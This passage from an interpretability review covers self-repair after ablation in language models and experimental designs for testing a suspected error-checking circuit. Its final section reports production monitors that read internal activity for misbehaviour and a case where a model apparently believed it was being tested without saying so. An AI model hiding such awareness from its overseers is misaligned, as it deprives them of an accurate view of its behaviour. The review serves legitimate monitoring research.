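Two different circuits can produce these numbers. In the first, a later neuron subtracts 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. Removing the head takes away both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.2. McGrath and colleagues call this *erasure*. In the second, the later neuron contributes nothing until the head is missing and then adds 0.3, so only this circuit contains a backup. An experimenter can tell the two apart by measuring the later neuron in the intact model, where it contributes −0.3 in the first circuit and zero in the second.

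### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested several families of models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They removed single attention heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. On average, the models made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and for some tokens the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

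The first involves no other component at all. Before a network computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. If the size is $S$ before the removal and $S'$ after it, and no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

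In an invented example, a head contributes 0.5 to a total logit of 15, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

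The second mechanism is erasure by small numbers of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. Such neurons often lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less once the head is removed. But the neurons differ from one text to another. In one small model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

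Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer improves a draft answer contained in its input. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had done it. In support, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup name movers began to copy names. This would be a real backup, but it would need no special mechanism for detecting damage.

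### Treating an ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. They measured the *verdict margin*, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the *core*, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin.

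They did not delete the core. They set its activity to a chosen point on the line between its value on the statement and its value on the paired statement:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the paired statement's value minus the statement's own. The *dose* $\lambda$ is +1 in the intact model. At 0, the core carries no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 it carries the signal for the opposite class.

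Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, though the experimenter usually doesn't know which. Suppose a core neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The neutral value is 2, halfway between them, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. In both cases, the network receives a stronger signal for "false" than either statement normally produces.

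Setting the neuron to its average is better because the doses then average close to 0 if true and false statements are equally common. But a dose can still be large when the two values in a pair are close together, and in Ahmad and colleagues' data it reached an absolute value of 5.1. Copying the value from a randomly chosen statement tends to give a dose near +1 or −1, more or less at random.

The researchers then measured the contribution of later parts of the network, mostly single neurons. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a later neuron's value with its value on the paired statement and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A positive contribution $E$ supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Since everything after the neuron can respond, this is a total effect. Their law is

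$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the neuron's contribution based on information from elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the core's signal changes the neuron's contribution. With invented values of 0.5 for own and −1.5 for $\gamma$, the contribution changes as follows.

| State of the core | Dose | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | −1.0 |
| No class signal | 0 | 0.5 |
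| Signal for the opposite class | −1 | 2.0 |

A neuron that follows one fixed rule can go from opposing the verdict to supporting it after an ablation, because its opposition disappears along with the signal it opposed. A backup switching on would look the same to someone who compared only the intact model with one ablated model. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

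### How well the law fits

The researchers tested 81 neurons and other directions that lie after the core and promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +0.5 and −0.5. The median prediction error was 9 per cent of each direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

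This test is less informative than it seems, because a straight line can come close to fitting even a true backup. If a backup contributed nothing while any of the normal signal remained, then rose steadily from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose −1, a line fitted at the same three doses would miss it by only about 8 per cent of its range at the half doses. A better test leaves out dose 0 and predicts the response there from a line fitted at the other four doses. That line would miss this backup by about 38 per cent of its range, whereas the median miss in the data was 9 per cent. Most of the directions therefore seem to respond gradually, although a median gives little information about the exceptions.

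Ahmad and colleagues feature one neuron for each model, and it behaves less like a backup than the invented neuron does. The table gives contributions calculated from their fitted lines and averaged over true and false statements.

| Model | Intact (+1) | No signal (0) | Opposite signal (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
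| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

All four still oppose the verdict when the core carries no signal, so removing the signal only weakens their opposition. The Qwen neuron begins to support the verdict only beyond a dose of −1, where the researchers go past the opposite signal and the law no longer holds. The same is true of 32 of the 53 directions for which they compare predicted and observed sign changes.

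A component can have a negative slope without opposing anything in the intact model. One Mistral neuron has a fitted own contribution of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model, 0.095 without the signal, and 0.188 with the opposite signal. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it could equally be called a backup that comes on gradually. Most of the larger counterweights do oppose the verdict in the intact model, so this problem affects the label more than the main finding.

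The same ambiguity affects their test on GPT-2 Small. They gave two name movers the signal for the other name and examined the known circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover, which clearly fits the idea of standing opposition. Five of the others were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. But a backup's contribution also grows as the name movers' signal fades, so the slopes alone don't show that these heads were opposing the name movers beforehand.

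### Whether one mechanism is enough

The dose law is a good explanation for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Their ablation copied a head's output from unrelated text, which amounts to a different dose each time. With the invented neuron above, a dose near +1 would leave the contribution at −1.0 and a dose near −1 would raise it to 2.0, so repair would be erratic even under a fixed rule. However, Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun Rushing and Nanda's experiment, which would be hard to do because the dose is defined only when each text has a partner with the opposite answer, and ordinary text has none.

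Normalisation also remains a separate mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in three of their featured neurons. But they swapped the core's signal for another, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. They accept that deletion studies still need to control for normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 per cent therefore still applies to ordinary ablations.

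The law holds only for doses between +1 and −1, and many ordinary ablations give doses outside this range. In GPT-2 Small, replacing one of the two name movers with its average did so for 40 per cent of sentence pairs. The components the researchers studied also account for a small share of the verdict. In three of the models, the counterweights they highlight restored between 6 and 11 per cent of the margin that the intervention had destroyed. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, measured the whole network's response.

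Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They make a strong case that standing opposition explains much of the apparent repair in one true-or-false task, but they don't show that self-repair in general has a single cause. Rushing and Nanda had already found such opposition in small sets of neurons, and the new work shows that it can be gradual and that it also involves attention heads.

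### Blocking the response

Another way to find out whether later components help is to stop them from changing. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this with the same name-completion task in Pythia, a family of models trained on identical data. They first divided the response to removing heads into parts:

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalisation}.$$

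The *deficit* is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and the *harm* is the actual fall in the right name's lead. *Release* is the weakening of heads that normally suppress the right name, and *backup* is the net change in everything else. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from release, 0.51 from backup and 0.14 from normalisation.

In the Pythia models, researchers removed heads with a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then held selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. In a further condition, they also held the suppressing heads. Negative harm in the table means the model favoured the right name more than before.

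| Parameters | Deficit | Harm | Harm, backups held | Harm, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Holding the backups fixed increased the harm in every model, so their response protects the answer. In the smallest model, most of the compensation came from release, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict. The table covers only the middle of the three damage levels the researchers tested, so it can't show whether the backups respond gradually or switch on all at once.

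The larger models repaired less. The 12-billion-parameter model still showed about two-thirds of the expected deficit, while the three smallest showed none. If this held for much larger models, ablation would give a more accurate picture of them. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and all of these models are far smaller than current ones. Large models may still be hard to disrupt because they spread a function over more components. One head accounted for 90 per cent of the positive backup response in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 34 heads in the largest.

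### Which kinds of recovery a network can have

Three of the four kinds of recovery in brains have counterparts in neural networks. The fourth, relearning, is impossible during a run because the network's weights don't change.

The first is *standing redundancy*, in which a second route already carries the same information and can preserve the answer without changing. The second is *immediate rebalancing*, which includes normalisation, released opposition and any backup heads that respond to the altered residual stream. In the zebra finches, rebalancing after the loss of an input took days. In a network, it happens in the same pass through the layers, so the experimenter can see the uncompensated loss only by holding the later components fixed, as Gupta and colleagues did.

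The third is *correction through generated text*, which resembles a change of strategy in an animal. In the countdown task, the larger reasoning model sometimes rejected a correct solution after an ablation, then wrote "Wait" and checked it again. Measuring the logits at the first word of the verdict excludes such corrections. The monkeys whose motion-sensitive neurons were suppressed had largely compensated after 500 trials, but a network with fixed weights responds to the 500th trial as it would have to the first, unless the earlier trials are still in its context.

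Brains and networks may also have backups for different reasons. Animals suffer injuries, so evolution could favour spare capacity. A language model in use never loses an attention head, so McGrath and colleagues found it surprising that a network would devote parameters to compensating for such a loss. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which could explain the backups.

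Standing opposition is a simpler explanation, because it could be useful in the intact model, and the repair would then be a side effect. Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative name movers reduce the loss from confident mistakes. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. They proposed that the suppressing heads correct this overshoot.

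### When a checking circuit seems to survive ablation

None of these studies examined a model checking its own answers. The closest is the true-or-false task, in which the model judges a statement someone else wrote. If checking circuits respond to damage in the same ways, though, a model might still label its errors correctly after an ablation, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the removed component played no part in checking.

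Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin for "wrong" when an answer is wrong and nothing when it is right. A second component partly offsets the head by subtracting 1.4 whenever the head is active. Other components add 1.0 for wrong answers and subtract 1.0 for right ones.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Head removed | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

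The model judges both answers correctly before and after the ablation, and the other components' contributions do not change. An experimenter who counted only verdicts would find no effect and might wrongly dismiss the head. If the experimenter knew that the head's direct effect was 2.0, they might instead wrongly conclude that a second checker had taken over.

The small total effect is accurate here in one sense, because the head and its counterweight together add only 0.6 in the intact model. If a backup had instead supplied the missing 1.4 after the removal, the head would have been adding the full 2.0 beforehand, and the ablation would have greatly understated its role. The ablation produces the same verdicts and margins in both cases, even though they support different conclusions about the head.

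The abilities a model keeps after an ablation can be more informative than those it loses. If the experimenter gives a head the same output for every answer, the head can no longer carry information about which answers are wrong. Weaker opposition from other components can make the loss smaller, but it can't supply that information. If the model can still tell right answers from wrong ones, that is therefore good evidence of a second source of information, though not that this source was idle before the ablation.

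Setting a checking head to zero may also make the model reject everything, because zero can be a stronger signal for "wrong" than a wrong answer normally produces. This could explain why the countdown model rejected nearly all of its correct solutions after the researchers set three heads to zero. Comparing those heads' normal outputs on right and wrong attempts would test this explanation. If it holds, the heads do influence the verdict, but the ablation added a false "wrong" signal, so it doesn't show how the model checks its solutions without them.

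## Testing a suspected checking circuit: which designs transfer

The three heads in the countdown model and the 26 latents in Llama-3.3-70B are reasonable candidates for parts of a checking circuit. The experiments so far don't show whether they register errors, help with the task itself, or only help produce the words of a verdict or correction. Brain researchers have experimental designs for separating these roles, and some of these designs work better in a network than in a brain.

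### What each design gains and loses

| Design in brains | Version in a network | Gain | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched recording | Probe right and wrong answers to the same question | Every unit, on as many trials as needed | The probe may judge the text for itself | Transfers, but only finds candidates |
| Lesion | Replace a component's output with its average | Same inputs before and after | Other components respond at once | Transfers if researchers also score right answers |
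| Timed disruption | Intervene only at chosen tokens | Exact timing, no click or twitch | The signal may be present at several tokens | Transfers best |
| Two-directional stimulation | Push activity towards its value on wrong or on right answers | Known direction and strength | May work through a route the model never uses | Transfers with checks on later layers |
| Two-site disruption | Remove a component and its possible backups together | Hundreds of possible backups within reach | Too many combinations to try them all | Transfers well |
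| Control site | Remove other components that match the candidates | Close matching on many properties | No anatomy to suggest a fair comparison | Needs a new basis for matching |

Researchers can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, read every value inside the network, and undo the intervention completely. If each run starts with a fresh context, practice can't distort the comparison, as it may have in the cingulotomy study.

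The main thing that doesn't transfer is the anatomical starting point. A neuroscientist who suspects the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) knows roughly where to find it in every patient and which regions connect to it. An attention head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another, so researchers have to search each model. The countdown model has 576 heads, which form more than 31 million possible sets of three. If none of the heads mattered and a researcher tested each at the 5 per cent level, about 29 would still seem to matter by chance.

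### Right answers by the wrong route

An intervention can also create activity that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that activation patching and related methods often do this. The unnatural activity is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers. But it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and the researcher then gets the expected result for the wrong reason.

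Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could catch such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest input it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive unless an intervention pushed its input past that threshold. The models had to choose a verb after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or pick "he" or "she". Liu and Chen then repeated each intervention with the pathways switched off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

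Two common measures of how far the altered activity is from natural activity at the point of intervention were nearly useless for picking out interventions that succeeded by the wrong route. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.62, and in the "he" or "she" task it was below 0.5 for every model. Keeping a steering vector within the natural range at its own layer is therefore a weak safeguard.

Liu and Chen's check uses later layers instead. Suppose a researcher adds an "error" direction while a model judges a correct answer, and the model calls the answer wrong. The researcher then repeats the run but keeps every neuron in later layers within its normal range for "wrong" verdicts. If the verdict changes back, the steering probably worked through an unnatural route. The check identified such cases with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the route pushed single neurons outside their normal range. It did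 much worse when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unnatural.

In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, with nothing planted, almost no successful interventions failed the check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successful interventions in one verb test failed it. That test used a direction trained to change the answer, while excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Training a direction this way seems especially risky, because training favours any route that changes the answer. Using the difference between average activity on wrong and right answers as the direction should be safer at moderate strengths.

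### A sequence of tests

Suppose a model answers trivia questions and then says whether each answer was right, and a researcher suspects that a small group of attention heads does the checking. The following steps would test this.

1. Sample several answers to each question, and train a probe on the heads' outputs to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Test it on new questions.
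2. Replace the heads' outputs with their averages while the model judges its answers, and count the flags on right answers as well as wrong ones. In separate runs, remove the same heads while the model answers, and measure its accuracy.
3. Push the heads' outputs towards their values on wrong answers while the model judges right ones, and the other way round. A checking signal should cause false alarms in one case and misses in the other.
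4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at several strengths, including some well within the natural range.
5. Remove the heads together with their possible backups, and compare the harm with that from removing each group alone.
6. Restrict the intervention to particular tokens after the answer, with the text held fixed so that the model can't be reacting to altered words.
7. Repeat everything on new tasks, including one that needs the same operations but involves no judgement of right and wrong.

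Scoring right answers in step 2 is essential because a lesion can abolish the difference between the responses to errors and to right answers without changing the response to errors, as in Maier and colleagues' patients. Step 4 is necessary because a single ablation can amount to almost any dose, as Ahmad and colleagues showed.

If the ablation in step 2 has no effect, the researcher should keep testing, because another component may do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. But switching A on when the input is off turns the output on. In a checking circuit built like this, either component could raise the alarm. Pushing one towards "wrong" would cause false alarms, even though removing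 it alone caused no misses, and removing both would stop all alarms.

For step 5, *Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a good template from the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The experimenters also used a much stricter control than randomly chosen heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the harm they caused, their overall effect on the output and their depth in the network. When they removed one of these sets instead of the name movers, their method could no longer find the backups (its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.40). The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

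A backup can also be at another token. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* studied the line break just after an answer in Gemma 3 27B, where the model's activity strongly predicts whether it will accept that answer. Ablations showed that the last token of the answer carried the same evaluation, so intervening at the line break alone could make the signal look unimportant. Probes could also read the evaluation at some later tokens where it had no causal role, so a researcher who chose tokens by probe accuracy alone could easily intervene in the wrong place.

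### Lost sensitivity or fewer reports

Counting the errors that a model flags doesn't show whether an ablation damaged its ability to detect them. In this invented example, a model has given 800 right and 200 wrong answers. Before any ablation, it flags 150 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. Let $H$ be the share of wrong answers that it flags and $F$ the share of right answers that it flags. The sensitivity and the criterion are then

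$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ is the same conversion as for the confidence ratings after magnetic stimulation. Here $H$ is 150/200, or 0.75, and $F$ is 40/800, or 0.05. Since $z(0.75) = 0.674$ and $z(0.05) = -1.645$, the sensitivity $d'$ is 2.32. A higher $c$ means that the model needs more evidence before it flags an answer.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
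|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 150 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.674 | −1.645 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Circuit A removed | 60 of 200 | 35 of 800 | −0.524 | −1.709 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Circuit B removed | 60 of 200 | 2 of 800 | −0.524 | −2.807 | 2.28 | 1.67 |

Removing either circuit reduces the number of errors caught from 150 to 60. Removing circuit A halves the model's sensitivity, while removing circuit B barely changes sensitivity but greatly raises the threshold for reporting an error. The share of correct verdicts would not reveal this difference, because it falls in both cases, from 91 per cent to 82.5 per cent without A and 85.8 per cent without B.

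The criterion $c$ also rises after the removal of A, but this doesn't mean the model became more cautious. The formula measures $c$ from the midpoint between the evidence for right and wrong answers. When wrong answers start to look more like right ones, the midpoint moves and $c$ rises, even if the model flags right answers about as often as before.

Researchers can check this calculation directly in a network, because they can read how strongly it favours "wrong" over "right" for every answer. They can then lower the threshold for a flag until the damaged model again flags 40 right answers. If $d'$ stays the same as the threshold changes, the model without B would then catch about 148 errors, nearly as many as the intact model, while the model without A would catch only about 64.

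The estimate for B is less certain than it looks, because it depends on two false alarms. With one false alarm, $d'$ would be 2.50, and with four it would be 2.05. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 2.8, so a moderate loss of sensitivity remains possible. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) recommends the standard corrections for such extreme proportions. A common one adds half a flag to each count and one answer to each total, which lowers $d'$ to 2.21. Collecting ten times as many right answers would help more, because it would roughly halve the width of the interval.

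The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) drops this assumption and estimates the two spreads from the data. If the evidence for wrong answers were 1.25 times as variable, a change in criterion large enough to reduce the false alarms from 40 to 2 would leave 80 errors flagged. The observed 60 would then mean that removing B had also reduced sensitivity.

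Another problem with comparing models or tasks is that a monitor may score well only because right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the M-ratio, which divides the sensitivity of confidence judgements by sensitivity on the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this approach where possible, but notes recent evidence that the ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and general confidence. An ablation experiment can avoid the problem by having the intact and damaged models judge the same 1,000 answers.

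Real models can also be reluctant to report errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its right answers to trivia questions but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones, despite a $d'$ of 1.67. When it judged plausible wrong answers that it had not written, $d'$ rose to 2.57 and its bias towards accepting answers shrank. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) warns that asking a model whether to keep or withdraw an answer may measure its response style as much as its monitoring.

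### Finding the same circuit twice

A researcher who repeated the search on slightly different questions might find a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how often this happens with a method called the *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, each of the same size and with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search again on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

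$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

$J$ averaged 0.56 across three small models and three simple language tasks. Two 20-connection circuits with this score would share about 14 connections. Circuits from paraphrased prompts or newly generated data were more stable, with a $J$ of about 0.8, possibly because a bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the original examples and repeats others, so it has less variety than a new dataset.

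The search settings could matter even more. For a task about years in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. In the name-completion task, two circuits of 6 and 9 connections shared just one. But the outputs of these last two circuits differed from the full model's on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so neither explained the model well.

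Much of the instability comes from differences between inputs. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured a connection's effect exactly, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. When they used a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Bertolazzi and colleagues used this kind of estimate to find their circuits for arithmetic errors, so their search would be worth repeating on resampled problems.

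Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average $J$ is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. For a checking circuit, researchers should resample questions and keep all the answers to each question together, because they are not independent. They should also set aside some questions for the final tests. But a stable circuit is not necessarily a checking circuit. Li and Subramani's circuits of whole components recurred from one example to the next, but mattered almost as much for other tasks as for their own.

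### Networks with nothing to find

Resampling shows whether a result is repeatable, but a method can repeatedly find something that isn't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of statistical tests, found "active" spots in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for networks, applying the whole method to a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism being sought.

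In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about the words, and the words alone reveal a lot about whether a review is positive.

To compare a result with $B$ null models, researchers can calculate

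$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of null models that score at least as well as the real one. If a probe for errors has an AUROC of 0.80 and 3 of 100 random networks match it, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 null models, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.048.

A test for a checking circuit would need more than one kind of null. One kind uses random networks that read the same questions and the trained model's answers. The labels should mark whether the trained model's answers are right, since a random network's own answers would nearly all be wrong. Any success would show how well the text alone predicts the labels. Another kind shuffles the "right" and "wrong" labels to test for errors caused by the search itself. After each shuffle, the researcher should repeat the whole search and keep the best head. The best head under the real labels should beat nearly all of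 these, which corrects for choosing it from 576 heads.

A head that helps to answer the question would pass both nulls, so passing them does not show that a component is specific to checking. Showing specificity requires the ablation in step 2, the matched sets of heads and the new tasks. A *sham* intervention, which replaces a value with itself, should change nothing and is mainly useful for finding mistakes in the code.

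### Perhaps there is no separate monitor

The most serious objection to this approach is that a network may have no separate monitor. Answering a question and judging an answer both require the relevant knowledge. If the same heads retrieve Marie Curie's birthplace for both purposes, the model can recognise a wrong answer without a specialised error-detecting component. A search for a checking circuit would then find parts of the circuit that produces answers.

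Theories of confidence similarly distinguish *first-order* systems, in which the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it, from *second-order* systems, in which confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* argues that Gemma is second-order. When Gemma was asked to check its wrong answers, the confidence it had stated predicted which ones it would accept (AUROC 0.74), but the probability it had originally given to the answer's words did not (0.48). Activity just after the answer also weakly predicted which errors Gemma would correct (0.61), while the model's outputs did not.

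*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also finds two partly separate kinds of confidence in a model, one closer to the process that generates the answer and one closer to the confidence stated in its output. Measures of the two correlate at only about 0.3 to 0.4, but noise in either measure would lower the correlation, so the underlying signals may be more closely related than that.

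These results make a single shared signal unlikely, but they don't show that separate components produce the two signals. Gemma evaluated each answer with the answer already in the text, so the same heads that first retrieved the fact could have repeated the retrieval with this longer input and produced a different result.

To test the objection, a researcher could remove many different sets of components, one set at a time. They would remove each set once only while the model answers, measuring the loss of accuracy, and once only while the model judges the original answers, measuring the loss of $d'$. If the objection is right, the two losses should be correlated across sets, and any set that seems to harm only judging on half of the questions should also harm answering on the other half. A set that repeatedly reduced $d'$ but not accuracy would be strong evidence against the objection,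 especially if other sets did the reverse.

Failing to find a separate monitor would be weak evidence that none exists unless the search could have found one. Researchers could test the search by training a small network with a known checking component, much as Liu and Chen planted pathways, and seeing whether the search recovers it. Partial overlap between the checking and task circuits, as in the flanker task, seems more likely than complete separation or complete overlap.

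### Internal monitors in practice

Developers already use tools that read a model's internal activity, mainly to look for misbehaviour rather than ordinary mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand networks completely towards nearer-term safety work, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

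*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One describes a vector of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

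Justifying the use of a monitor outside the network takes less evidence than supporting a theory of how the network checks itself. If the monitor reliably separates right from wrong answers on new questions, with few false alarms, overseers can use it even if the model doesn't use the signal the monitor detects. They would have to retest it whenever the developers retrain the model, because a signal the model doesn't need could disappear without any change in the model's answers.
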